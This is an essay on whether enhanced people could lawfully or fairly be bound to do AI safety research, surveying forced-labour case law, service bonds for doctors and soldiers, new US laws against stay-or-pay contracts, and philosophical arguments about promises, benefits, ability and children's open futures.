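In civilian employment, judges in many countries seldom order anyone to work, because they can't supervise the quality of the work and because forcing one person to serve another is too close to servitude. They are much more willing to make someone who leaves pay for breaking a contract. For example, no court would have ordered Eng Kai Er back into the laboratory, but A*STAR could charge her more than S$740,000 for leaving.

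Judges can sometimes bar a person from other jobs instead. In 1852 the opera singer Johanna Wagner, who had promised to sing only at one London theatre, accepted a better offer from another. In *Lumley v Wagner* the court could not make her sing, but it barred her from singing for the rival. A sponsor might want a similar order to keep a researcher out of AI companies, but would be very unlikely to get one in California, where several of the largest are based. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) summarises state law as voiding almost every contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession.

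English and American courts also limit how much someone can be made to pay for leaving early. The parties can fix damages in advance, but a judge won't enforce a sum that amounts to a punishment. American judges generally ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the sponsor's loss. Since 2015, English judges have asked whether it is out of all proportion to the sponsor's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Suppose a sponsor spent 300,000 on an enhancement and set a penalty of 5,000,000 to discourage rival employers. The penalty would probably fail the American test. The sponsor might do better in England by arguing that it needed the person's research and could not buy it elsewhere.

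### Debt and forced labour

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. In 1867 Congress also banned peonage, which means making people work to pay off a debt. Some Southern states got round both rules by making it a crime to leave a job while owing the employer money.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state can't make someone work for another person by treating a failure to serve or repay as a crime. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, had signed a one-year contract in December 1907 at $12 a month and taken a $15 advance. He left after little more than a month. Alabama law treated leaving without repaying as sufficient evidence that he had meant to defraud his employer, and did not let him testify about his intentions. He was convicted and faced 136 days of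 hard labour if he couldn't pay the fine and costs. The Court overturned his conviction, but the employer could still sue him for the money.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that if a labour contract was fair, a state could add a criminal penalty to the civil one, since both gave the worker a reason to keep his word. But the criminal penalty leaves a worker who can't repay $15 with no real choice, because he can avoid prison only by working.

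A very large civil debt can have a similar effect. Under American federal law, a threat of serious financial harm can now make work forced labour. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that a group of nursing homes had broken this law by threatening Filipino nurses with a $25,000 charge for leaving early. A sponsor therefore can't assume a bond is lawful just because the penalty is money.

Most countries have also accepted two conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The 1930 convention defines forced labour as work that someone does under the threat of any penalty and has not volunteered for. The 1957 convention forbids governments to use forced labour for several purposes, including political punishment and mobilising workers for economic development. A government that drafted enhanced people to help its AI industry overtake another country's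 would break the 1957 convention. If it called the work safety research instead, it would still need an exception to the 1930 definition.

The exceptions to the ban on forced labour include compulsory military service, normal civic duties and emergencies. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) describes a 1963 case in which Norway required a dentist to work for a year in the far north. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, rejected the dentist's complaint. Two of its members thought the service was reasonable in an emergency that threatened the community's well-being.

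A government that believed AI might kill everyone could claim a far graver emergency than a shortage of dentists. It would have more difficulty justifying a plan to enhance embryos and draft them as adults, because the plan would take two decades to produce its first worker and so would be hard to call an emergency measure.

### The Greek army doctor

Georgios Chitos entered the medical section of Greece's military academy in 1986, when he was about 18. The army paid him a salary while he took a free six-year medical degree, and in return he owed 18 years of service. From 1996 to 2001 he trained as an anaesthetist on an officer's pay, which also obliged him to serve for five years after the training. He resigned as a colonel in January 2006, aged 37.

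A 2004 law allowed officers to buy out their remaining service by paying the basic monthly wage for their rank, multiplied by the number of months left. The army calculated that Chitos still owed nine years and four months, and demanded €106,960, or about €950 a month. Stamp duty and another levy brought the total to €109,527.

Chitos appealed to Greece's Court of Audit, which suspended the demand while it considered his case. The tax office ordered him to pay anyway. In May 2010 it added more than €13,000 in interest, but offered to cancel 80% of that if he paid by the end of the month. He paid €112,156. In 2013 the Court of Audit ruled that the army should have counted his specialist training as service. This reduced the charge to €49,978, and the state refunded nearly €60,000.

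Chitos also complained that Greece had subjected him to forced labour, which Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. In *Case of Chitos v. Greece* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in his favour but did not object to the bond itself. It thought Chitos had known what he would owe in return for a free degree and a salary. A state may forbid officers to resign for a time, or charge those who do, to recover its costs and keep enough officers. The Court considered €49,978 reasonable because it was less than two-thirds of the pay and allowances he had received during his training.

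The violation was in how Greece collected the money. Its officials disregarded two court orders suspending payment, demanded the whole sum at once, and failed to tell him that he could pay in instalments. If he had waited for the appeal, interest of 12% to 13% would have kept accruing. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Procedure imposed on a resigned army officer*, the Court awarded him €5,000 for non-financial harm and €5,000 in costs.

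Chitos had stopped working for the army four years before he paid. The judgment therefore implies that an oppressive charge for leaving can violate the ban on forced labour even after the person has left. The Convention binds the states that signed it, and they must also protect people from forced labour by private employers, so the judgment matters to private sponsors too.

The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a separate treaty, the European Social Charter, had earlier criticised Greece for binding career officers for too long. The old rule required officers to serve for three times the length of their studies and gave them no way to leave early. In 2010 Greece's highest administrative court found that this rule violated the Charter. The 2004 law had already reduced the term to twice the length of the studies and introduced the buy-out, but a military doctor who specialised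 could still owe 12 years of service plus another five.

A federation of public-sector unions challenged those terms in complaint 115/2015. The committee rejected the forced labour claim by 13 votes to 1 in September 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *European Federation of Employees in Public Services (EUROFEDOP) v. Greece*. It also unanimously rejected a claim that the terms violated the right to leave the country. The shorter term and the buy-out presumably helped Greece's case.

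An adult in Europe could therefore probably sign a valid bond, even a fairly long one, in return for enhancement, if the terms were clear and the price of leaving stayed close to what the sponsor had spent. The sponsor should also accept instalments and stop collecting while a court considers an appeal. But the European Court also asks whether the burden is so disproportionate to the benefits that nobody could be said to have accepted it voluntarily. The sponsor would have a stronger case on this point if the enhancement worked as promised and had no serious side effects.

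### New laws against charging people who leave

California has gone much further than the European judges. For contracts made from 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 692 (AB 692) bans employment terms that require workers to pay an employer, a training provider or a debt collector if they leave a particular employer. Employers also can't require workers to sign a separate contract with such a term. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *California Bans Stay or Pay Employment Clauses* (2025), called it the most comprehensive law of its kind so far.

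New York's governor signed the Trapped at Work Act in December 2025. The act forbids employers to make a job conditional on an "employment promissory note", an agreement to pay the employer if the employee leaves before a set time. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibiting the use of employment promissory notes and other similar provisions* (2026), such a note is void. Amendments signed in February 2026 delayed the act, but sources disagree on the new starting date. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives 13 February 2027, while WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026), published in November, gives 19 December 2026, a date other firms also give.

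New York and California both allow some repayment agreements. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York Amends the Trapped at Work Act* (2026) lists New York's conditions for recovering tuition fees, which closely resemble California's. FindLaw's *Prohibiting the use of employment promissory notes and other similar provisions* (2026) contains the section on bonuses, and Lewandoski's *New York* (2026) gives the fines.

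| | California, AB 692 | New York, Trapped at Work Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In force for contracts made since 1 January | Due to take effect on 19 December |
| People protected | Workers, including job applicants and trainees | Employees and job applicants |
| Tuition fees | Employer may recover the cost of an outside degree that the job does not require; the debt falls with service | Employer may recover the cost of a transferable credential; the debt falls with service |
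| Bonuses | Employer may reclaim a signing bonus for up to two years, without interest | Employer may reclaim bonuses and relocation money, unless it misrepresented the job |
| Dismissal without misconduct | No repayment of tuition or signing bonus | No repayment of tuition or bonus |
| Other exceptions | Government loan repayment and forgiveness, approved apprenticeships, home purchases | Sabbaticals for educators, programmes agreed with a union, property the employee chose to buy |
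| Cost to the employer | The worker's losses or $5,000 per worker, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | $1,000 to $5,000 per violation |

The trucking contracts that Hoffman and Burks studied would probably be illegal if introduced in California now, because a commercial driving licence isn't a degree and the trucking company charged drivers it had dismissed as well as those who quit.

An enhancement isn't a degree, so a Californian employer couldn't use the tuition exception to recover its cost. The employer could pay a signing bonus that the employee then spent on enhancement, but it could reclaim the money only during the first two years, which is very little service in return for an expensive enhancement. It would also have to let the employee choose to receive the bonus at the end of the two years instead, with no risk of having to repay it.

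A foundation that employed nobody might have more freedom, because AB 692 concerns debts that fall due when someone leaves "a specific employer". If the foundation paid for an enhancement and counted safety work at any organisation towards the obligation, moving between those jobs would not trigger a payment. A court might accept that distinction or decide that the foundation was acting for the employers. The foundation's argument would be stronger if people had a wider choice of work, which is another reason to bind them to a field rather than to one institute.

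### Public bonds for doctors

Governments have kept more freedom to run their own schemes. California exempts government programmes that repay or forgive loans, and in 2019 India's Supreme Court upheld compulsory service bonds for doctors who take advanced training in government medical colleges. The terms vary between Indian states. West Bengal required three years of service or a payment of 3 million rupees.

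Doctors argued in *Association of Medical Super Speciality Aspirants and Residents v. Union of India* that these bonds violated their rights to personal liberty and to practise their profession. The judges replied that the doctors had known the terms when they accepted their places, that the public had paid for much of their training, and that the states needed specialists in public hospitals. The judges had concerns about how much the terms differed and how rigid some were, and suggested a uniform national policy.

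A government that paid for an adult's enhancement could use much the same defence. The hardest part would be showing that it needed that person's work. A hospital can show that it can't perform surgery without an anaesthetist, but nobody can say how many more alignment researchers a country needs. A private foundation would have a weaker defence, because it could not claim to be spending taxpayers' money or running a public service.

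### Boys who joined the navy

Someone who signs before turning 18 has more protection. In English and American law, minors can cancel most contracts, often until shortly after they come of age, but the adult on the other side remains bound. Contracts for necessities are an exception. English courts also enforce contracts for work or training if the terms as a whole benefit the young person.

*De Francesco v Barnum* (1890) concerned a girl of 14 apprenticed for seven years to a teacher of stage dancing. She could not marry or accept outside work without his permission, but he did not have to find her any engagements or pay her when she had none. When she went to perform for the showman P. T. Barnum, the teacher sued but lost because the terms were so one-sided. The judge warned against turning contracts of service into contracts of slavery. A sponsor who offered a gifted 15-year-old a good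 education and a short, paid term of service would have a much better case, but couldn't be certain of winning.

Armies and navies have long been exempt from these rules. In the 1960s Britain's Royal Navy accepted boys of 15, with their parents' consent, for nine years counted from their 18th birthday, so a boy could owe 12 years in total. Four young men who had joined the navy or army at 15 or 16 tried to leave, then took their cases to the European Commission of Human Rights. One had slashed his wrists on the night he was due back on his ship. Another was a promising boxer whose younger brother had offered to serve in his place. The father of a third had taken out a second mortgage to buy his son's discharge, but the army ruled that the application was too early.

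The Commission rejected all four complaints in *W., X., Y. and Z. v. the United Kingdom* (1968). It decided that the exception for military service covered volunteers as well as conscripts, so the applicants' service could not be forced labour. It also decided that their youth did not make their service servitude, which is a more serious condition. The Commission reasoned that the law protects minors from rash promises by requiring a parent's consent, and that these parents had consented. That describes German contract law better than English law, under which a parent's signature doesn't usually stop a minor from cancelling a contract.

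Hansard (1968), the official record of British parliamentary debates, reports that one member asked why boys in the forces lacked the protection that other minors had. The minister replied that enlistment was "not, in legal terms, a contract". A government committee had recommended letting boys leave within three months after turning 18. The minister refused because boys made up about 70% of the navy's recruits and he feared that it could not replace those who left. But he doubled the initial period in which they could leave freely, from three months to six.

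The minister also pointed out that more than 125,000 current and recent servicemen had joined as boys, while campaigners had found only 100 cases of hardship in ten years. That is weak evidence that the rest were content, since a boy who knew the navy would refuse him had little to gain by complaining.

The Defence Council's *Armed Forces (Terms of Service) (Amendment) Regulations 2011* gave recruits in all the British armed services a general right to leave if they give notice before their 18th birthday. The notice period is at most three months, and the army requires only 14 days, according to a defence ministry answer published by Parallel Parliament. The Defence Council (2026) has also created a Royal Air Force engagement of 12 to 24 months, which recruits, including adults, can leave after six months on 28 days' notice.

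The 2011 right to leave expires on the recruit's 18th birthday, whereas the committee in the 1960s wanted recruits to have a chance to leave just after it, when they could decide as adults. A sponsor of enhanced teenagers could follow the committee's advice by asking them to sign again at 18, with no debt for those who refuse.

The *Chitos* judgment also removed part of the basis for the 1968 decision. The European Court now applies the military exception only to conscripts, so it would have to consider whether a boy's 12-year term was a disproportionate burden. Greece lost *Chitos* even though it had used much milder pressure than the navy used on those boys.

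### A child enhanced before birth

No court appears to have ruled on whether people can be bound to serve by an agreement someone else made before they were born. Any answer must be inferred from rules made for other people, but most of those rules support the same conclusion.

An embryo can't sign a contract. Parents can make many decisions for a child, such as choosing a school or agreeing to medical treatment, but their authority ends when the child becomes an adult. If they promised that their daughter would do safety research from 25 to 35, a court would almost certainly refuse to hold her to it, because they would have no authority over her at those ages. A clinic would have even less power to bind her, since it isn't her guardian. The parents in the 1968 case did help to bind their sons, but the boys had also enlisted themselves.

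Forced-labour law would be a further obstacle. Chitos argued that he had never really volunteered, but his argument failed because he had applied to the academy and accepted its salary on known terms. A person enhanced as an embryo would have done neither, so if a state or sponsor threatened her with a real penalty for refusing to serve, the work would probably meet both parts of the ILO's definition of forced labour.

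The sponsor might give up the service and bill her for the enhancement instead. The European Court let Greece recover its costs, but from someone who had chosen to take the benefit. In general, people don't have to pay for a benefit they never asked for and could not refuse, even a valuable one. An 18-year-old could reasonably reply that her parents bought the enhancement and that the sponsor should seek payment from them.

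A contract with the parents is the sponsor's best chance of recovering money. The parents could promise to repay the cost of embryo selection if their child had not entered safety work by age 30, but it is uncertain whether a court would enforce this. The contract would legally bind only the parents, but it would also put pressure on the child in the same way that a guarantor's debt does. The *Guide on Article 4* notes that a penalty can be psychological, and a judge might decide that threatening someone's parents with financial ruin qualifies. Some judges might also refuse to enforce a contract that gives parents a financial stake in their child's career.

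Sponsors could look for a country with weaker rules, as Preventive did for embryo editing. But the enhanced adult could move away, and courts elsewhere would be unlikely to enforce a duty they regarded as forced labour.

A government could instead pass a law requiring enhanced people to serve, as it can conscript soldiers or summon jurors. The European Court has accepted some civic duties of this kind. In 2010 it allowed Germany to require a doctor to take part in an emergency medical service because the work was paid, belonged to his normal profession, was based on solidarity and was not too burdensome. But the Court also holds that an ordinary duty can become unlawful if the state discriminates in choosing who must perform it. A law that applied only to people whose parents had selected or edited their embryos would therefore be very hard to defend. A law requiring every qualified AI researcher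 to help for a few weeks in an emergency would have a much better chance, but it would apply to enhanced people because of their profession, not their genes.

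## Would it be fair to oblige enhanced people to do safety work?

A court would probably refuse to make a woman serve because her parents chose her embryo. But legislatures can change the law, and people can have moral duties that no court enforces. A duty to do safety work might come from a promise, a debt for the enhancement, unusual ability or an emergency.

Much of the relevant philosophy concerns doctors who leave poor countries. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor but responsible government may require newly trained doctors to serve for a limited time before they leave. Michael Blake, her co-author, replies that, outside an extreme emergency, it may not hold them even for a day. In a review of the book, Kolers notes that Brock and Blake have almost identical basic moral commitments. They disagree about when other people's needs can justify compulsion.

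### What a promise can bind

Suppose an adult understands a sponsor's offer, has good alternatives and accepts enhancement in return for five years of safety work. She ought to keep her word, not least because the sponsor spent its money on her and turned someone else away. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who encourages others to rely on a promise takes on new moral obligations to them. That person may sometimes be right to break the promise, but can't ignore what the others would lose.

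Mill also thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. Society lets people make their own choices because it values their freedom, and a man who sells himself gives up that freedom for good. Mill added that people should have some liberty to withdraw from almost any contract that isn't about money. A five-year bond with an affordable buy-out easily passes this test, but a bond for life fails it, and a bond that nobody could afford to buy out comes close to failing.

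Another problem is that enhancement may change what the signer cares about. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her to. In middle age he begs her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists and so can't release her from it.

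Most people would not go so far as to treat the later self as a different person. A borrower who changes a great deal between 25 and 35 still owes the mortgage, and an enhanced person who still has the enhancement can hardly claim that someone else agreed to the bond. But the Russian expected his judgement to get worse, while someone who signs up for enhanced intelligence expects hers to get better. If she later concludes that the sponsor's research is useless, it would be odd for the sponsor to ignore the judgement it paid to improve, though it could still fairly ask for its money back.

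Stanczyk (2016), in *Managing skilled migration*, argues that consent can't justify every term in a contract. If you freely agree to stay in someone's house for two years and later want to leave, nobody may keep you there, because freedom of movement is a basic liberty that a contract can't cancel. Stanczyk applies this to schemes that withhold doctors' diplomas, since a doctor without one can't get a job or a visa abroad. The schemes may still be permissible, but they need a stronger justification than the doctor's consent. The same objection would apply to a sponsor that held an enhanced person's passport, but not to one that only asked for repayment.

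The philosopher Ryan Pevnick thinks a person's agreement to a bond matters a great deal, provided that they had other reasonable options. *Brain drain and compulsory service programs* (2016) imagines a very rich country where donors fund medical scholarships in return for a year's work in its least popular province. The scheme seems perfectly fair, even though nobody there is in desperate need and money isn't scarce. It would stop being fair if the government closed all the private medical schools to drive students into it. Similarly, a bond for enhancement is fair as long as people can live well without enhancement. If employers came to expect enhancement for most good jobs, people who could get it only by signing a bond would have much less choice.

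Young scholars usually have plenty of options, and enhanced ones would have more than most, but they lack experience. Mill thought officials should warn an adult about a dangerous bridge rather than forcibly stop him from crossing, but he made an exception for children. A seventeen-year-old is close to the line between childhood and adulthood, so a scholarship bond is easier to defend if the student can confirm it after a year or two, as West Point cadets do.

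The argument from promising does not apply to someone enhanced before birth, because she promised nothing. Her parents may have made a promise about her, as the parents of child monks did, but their promise can bind only themselves.

### Paying for a benefit nobody asked for

Perhaps an enhanced person owes something because she gained from what others did. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into the principle of fair play. He added that the enterprise must be just and that the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits.

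In his 1974 objection, Robert Nozick imagined that your neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the street. Each of them runs it for a day, telling stories and playing records, and you sometimes enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you would owe them nothing, because people can't put you under an obligation by giving you something you didn't ask for and then asking for something in return.

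George Klosko gives the best answer to Nozick. He argues that some benefits are so important that we can assume everyone wants them. National defence protects people whether or not they ask for it, and it seems unfair for them to refuse their share of the burden. High intelligence isn't indispensable, because most people live decently without it. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be indispensable, but everyone would benefit from it, so by Klosko's argument everyone would have to share the burden, not only enhanced people.

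It isn't clear that enhancement benefits the child. Julian Savulescu argues that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. The ethicist Ronald Green disagrees in The Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children?*, partly because nobody can predict which traits will improve a life. He describes a college roommate who earned straight Cs and became far richer than his more studious friends. One example proves little, and Green himself says that money isn't the measure of a person. But a sponsor that demands something in return has to show that it gave the child something good, and a high score on an intelligence test might not be enough.

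Embryo selection raises another difficulty because, unlike editing, which may make a particular child cleverer than she would have been, it only determines which child is born. If the parents had chosen a different embryo, they would have had a different child. The selected child could therefore owe her sponsor only for her existence, and children don't normally owe anyone service for being born.

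Some philosophers think parents should also consider other people's interests when selecting a child. *Creating Future People* (Anomaly, 2024) describes procreative altruism, the principle that parents should select a child likely to contribute more to others' welfare than any alternative child would. This might give parents a reason to want a child who would become a safety researcher. But the principle covers only the parents' choice, not what the child must do once she grows up.

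Blake's *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration* (2016) discusses a related case from the novel *Stoner*, in which a farmer's son goes to college to study agriculture but takes up literature instead. His parents had made sacrifices and expected him back on the farm. Blake says that Stoner has some duty to consider other people's interests, but that his parents can't demand that he fulfil it by farming. Blake adds that the comparison might fail if leaving caused "wholesale devastation" for those left behind. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would say that it does fail here, but then the argument rests mainly on the danger and very little on the cost of the education.

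The argument for repayment is much stronger when someone knowingly accepted the benefit. An adult who consented to enhancement, like someone who accepted a scholarship, should presumably return a fair share of the cost if she leaves early. Brock argues, in Kolers's summary, that a poor government may spend scarce taxes on training only as an investment for its taxpayers, so it is entitled to a return. This reasoning applies less well to private sponsors, because a philanthropist may give money away. Even if she owes money, the person is still free to do other work.

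### Greater ability, greater duty

Most people think that a strong swimmer has a stronger duty than a weak one to rescue a drowning person. If enhanced people could reduce the danger from AI much more than others could, perhaps they have a stronger duty to try. This argument doesn't depend on their having made a promise or owing a debt, so it could apply to someone enhanced before birth.

*How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent, 2014) discusses a similar question in medicine, whether a tired surgeon might one day have a duty to take a drug that improves attention. It points out that surgeons acquired a duty to wash their hands in carbolic acid only once it was cheap, easy to get and proven to prevent infection. Society also expects drivers with epilepsy to take drugs that affect their brains, for other people's safety. An Australian health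 authority has suggested that tired surgeons take up to 400 milligrams of caffeine, or five to six cups of coffee.

Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber's *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?* sets out a way to investigate whether professionals also acquire more responsibilities when they are enhanced. Both works concern people in jobs they have already chosen. A surgeon who finds the extra duties too heavy can leave surgery, and the epileptic driver can stop driving, but someone enhanced as an embryo can't give up her enhancement. At most, the argument suggests that an enhanced person who becomes a safety researcher should meet a higher standard in that job.

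The philosopher Michael Sandel fears that enhancement will cause an "explosion" of responsibilities, because people will have to answer for things they once left to chance. An enhanced person might feel guilty about every problem she could have solved. In *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion*, Gordon (2024) concludes that this worry is not a good reason to resist cognitive enhancement. A moral duty can also have limits. Someone who could cure diseases, design safer AI and reform a government has only one working life, so she isn't at fault for failing to do all three.

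Karl Marx's slogan "from each according to their ability" needs a similar limit. In *Productive Justice*, an encyclopedia article on who should do the work a just society needs, Berkey (2026) thinks it implausible that people must do as much as possible of whatever work is most productive. On a more reasonable reading, each person does a fair share of work and directs it where it will help most. An enhanced person might then owe a normal working week rather than an eighty-hour one.

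It is also hard to say where her work would help most. Joseph Carens has argued that people should generally contribute by taking the best-paid work, since in standard economic theory this maximises the social value of their efforts. By that rule, an enhanced person who joined the highest-paying AI company would be doing her duty. Berkey reports the objection that markets pay little or nothing for some valuable work, such as looking after relatives. Safety research has much the same problem, because its benefits are distant and shared by everyone. But if pay is not the guide, somebody has to decide whether safety work is more valuable than curing cancer, and informed people disagree about that.

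### Enforcing a duty

Even if an enhanced person ought to do safety work, it doesn't follow that anyone may force her to. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. She prefers gardening when both jobs pay the same, but would practise medicine if it paid more than twice as much. As a doctor on ordinary pay, she would help many badly off people and still enjoy her life more than most. Cohen thought it would be wrong for her to refuse to practise medicine at that pay, but also wrong for the state to force her.

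Critics have attacked this position from opposite directions. Berkey describes Paula Casal's objection that a society where everyone felt bound to take the most useful job would not really have freedom of occupation, even without coercion. An enhanced person who grew up being told that she must save the world might well agree. Cécile Fabre argues that if badly off people have such a strong claim to help, Cohen has no good reason to rule out coercion.

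Kieran Oberman, who thinks poor countries may sometimes restrict emigration, regards enforcing people's duties to others as an everyday function of law. In *Emigration in a Time of Cholera* (2016), he distinguishes enforcing a duty that someone already has from using that person as a tool for others' benefit. Blake replies that many real duties are not the state's to enforce. Believing that others have a duty to become vegan, for example, doesn't entitle you to use the law to stop them from eating cheeseburgers. Blake thinks the state must offer people a justification that they could accept as individuals with their own interests and limited altruism.

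Pevnick finds this test less decisive than it looks. A sick woman with no doctor could also ask what justifies a rule that lets every doctor leave, and the justification would be the doctors' interests, not hers. Either policy requires somebody to give up something important, though the doctor's sacrifice under compulsion is easier to see than the patient's when doctors are free to leave.

Pevnick's reply is persuasive when officials know who needs help and what would help them. For example, a nurse can make villagers safer by vaccinating them. A law compelling AI safety research would enforce a much vaguer duty, on a subject where experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Blake's objection is therefore stronger against this law than against a year of compulsory medical service.

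### Drafting people in an emergency

Many people accept that a country under attack may conscript soldiers. If AI threatened everyone's life, a government might claim the same right to conscript the people best able to prevent a disaster. Governments have conscripted members of particular professions before. During the Korean War, the United States drafted doctors, starting with those it had helped train or had excused from earlier service so they could study.

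Lucas Stanczyk provides the fullest philosophical case for such powers in a 2012 article, also called "Productive Justice". As Berkey explains, it starts from three beliefs that many people hold but that can't all be true:

- People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job.
- The state may not force people into jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as in national defence.
- Justice requires a society to provide more than basic liberties, including basic medical care.

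Suppose no doctor will work in a poor region. If no doctor has a duty to go and the state may not send one, it is hard to explain why the lack of care is unjust. Higher pay may solve this, but a poor country may not be able to afford it, and some jobs might attract too few people at any salary. Stanczyk would allow the state to compel service if it shares the burden fairly. Stanczyk's doctoral dissertation *From Each* (2012) also argues that a just state may sometimes assign urgent jobs.

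An AI catastrophe would threaten people's lives and liberties, not just their access to a clinic, so even someone who held the second belief might allow conscription to prevent it. But Stanczyk defends compulsory medical service partly on the grounds that students who don't want to serve can choose another profession. An adult could similarly avoid a duty to do safety work by refusing enhancement, but a person enhanced before birth could not.

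A service duty that people can avoid by choosing another career can discourage them from entering the profession. Berkey imagines a country that needs 1,000 new doctors a year and introduces two years of compulsory service. The rule puts off so many students that only 800 now qualify, and the poor regions still lack care. To be sure of enough doctors, the government might have to conscript people into medical school, which few would accept. Berkey therefore prefers to say that individuals can have a duty to help voluntarily. Drafting enhanced adults could likewise discourage enhancement, and drafting AI experts could discourage people from studying AI.

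In *How should poor developing states blend concern for citizens' needs, liberties, rights* (2016), Brock compares compulsory medical service to jury duty. Jurors put their plans on hold because other people have a right to a fair trial, and Brock argues that basic health care matters just as much. But jury duty is short and falls on nearly all competent adults, and Brock proposes only one year of service, with a right to buy out. Luara Ferracioli objected that such a scheme could allow officials to guard the door of a restaurant to stop a doctor from working there for her father. Brock replied that nothing in the proposal permits physical force. These limits make Brock's scheme reasonable, but also a poor precedent for ten years of compulsory research.

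Pevnick doubts that conscription is a good precedent, because it too is controversial for letting a government take over a central part of someone's life. Governments that can't keep skilled people by treating them well may also be the most likely to abuse a power to make them stay.

Oberman gives five conditions that must hold before a government may restrict emigration to keep doctors. The last is that the doctors have a duty to stay in the country. If researchers were drafted, the equivalent condition would be that they have a duty to do the work in person.

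| Condition | What a government would have to show before drafting people into safety work |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Milder measures, such as better pay or limits on AI development, would not prevent the disaster |
| Efficacy | There is convincing evidence that drafting people would help to prevent it |
| Proportionality | The length and strictness of the service are in proportion to the danger |
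| Duty to assist | The people it drafts already have a duty to help |
| Duty to do the work in person | They can't help enough in another way, such as by paying for research, and the work would not cause them particular hardship |

Necessity would be especially hard to show. Oberman argues that the Berlin Wall was unnecessary even if East Germany could not have survived without it, because the government could have reformed instead. A government that let companies build dangerous AI and then drafted researchers to make it safe would be open to the same criticism. It should restrict the companies first. If the restrictions worked, it would have time to attract researchers with good salaries.

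The government would also have to produce evidence that compulsory research works, because Oberman puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts the right. Briefly drafting people who already work on AI might meet all five conditions in a severe crisis, but a plan to enhance children and draft them twenty years later almost certainly would not.

### The slavery of the talented

Ronald Dworkin noticed a problem with treating talent as a resource that belongs to everyone. He imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same amount of money. If they also auctioned their labour, others would bid a great deal for a brilliant surgeon's time. To keep any free time, she would have to outbid them, and she could afford that only by performing surgery. Someone with no special talent could buy his own time cheaply and spend it fishing. Dworkin called this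 the slavery of the talented and left labour out of the auction.

The same objection applies to taxing people on what they could earn instead of what they do earn. *Endowment taxation and equality* explains that such a tax may force someone into a high-paying job she dislikes, taking away her freedom of occupation. Suppose a woman could earn 1,000,000 a year at an AI company and the tax takes 30% of that. She would owe 300,000 whatever she did, which is more than the 200,000 she would earn as a safety researcher. The tax would therefore push her into the job that a sponsor of safety work least wanted her to take.

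*Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) rejects the claim that Dworkin's auction would enslave the talented in particular, and argues that leaving labour out of the auction creates an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify. Even so, saying that able people should share what they earn is different from saying that others may choose their work. An ordinary income tax makes able people share their earnings but leaves them free to choose their jobs.

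Stanczyk admits a similar limit. A government may not take someone's kidney by force, even to save a life, so urgent need can't override every right. Brock concedes that such cases raise hard questions, but replies that poor countries face the different problem of providing very basic health care. Compulsory research falls somewhere between giving up a kidney and working for a year in a rural clinic. It doesn't interfere with the researcher's body, but good research occupies her thoughts as few jobs do, and she can't easily put it aside at the end of the day.

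### The right to an open future

In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than state law allowed. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised the decision because it narrowed the careers open to those children. Feinberg argued that children have rights in trust, such as the right to choose a career, which adults must save for them until they are old enough to use them. Parents can violate this right in advance by leaving the child no real choice when she grows up.

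Feinberg thought that irreversible decisions should wait, where possible, until the child can make them. *Is selecting better than modifying?* applies this to gene editing, but the decision to edit an embryo can't wait that long. The usual reply is that genes don't determine how a life goes. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* argues that editing closes off a child's future only if a particular genotype reliably produces a particular kind of person, which it generally doesn't. It also asks how anyone could measure whether one future is more open than another, and whether closing off some choices is always bad.

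Higher intelligence would usually open more careers than it closed, so Feinberg's argument is a weak objection to enhancing intelligence. It is a strong objection to assigning the child a career, because a duty to do safety research until 35 would take away many of the choices that her ability had given her. Parents could also limit her choices without a contract, by teaching her nothing else or by constantly telling her that the world depends on her.

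Parents shape their children's interests, and few people think it wrong for a doctor to hope that her daughter will study medicine. A family that cares about AI safety may likewise explain why and introduce their child to people who work on it. Feinberg's principle requires only that they leave the child able to do something else.

### Being made for a purpose

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has a deeper worry about enhancement. A girl whose parents make her take piano lessons can later quarrel with them and give up the piano, but she can't give up genes they chose for her. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* summarises his fear that someone who learns that others designed part of her may no longer see her body and life plan as entirely her own. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (2022) explains that he contrasts what people make with what nature gives them,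 including the chance combination of genes at conception. He thinks this chance helps people see themselves as moral agents.

One reply is that nobody chooses their own genes. An ordinary child gets hers by chance and still regards her life as her own. A designed child could do so too, particularly if her parents chose traits that are useful in many kinds of life, such as health or a good memory.

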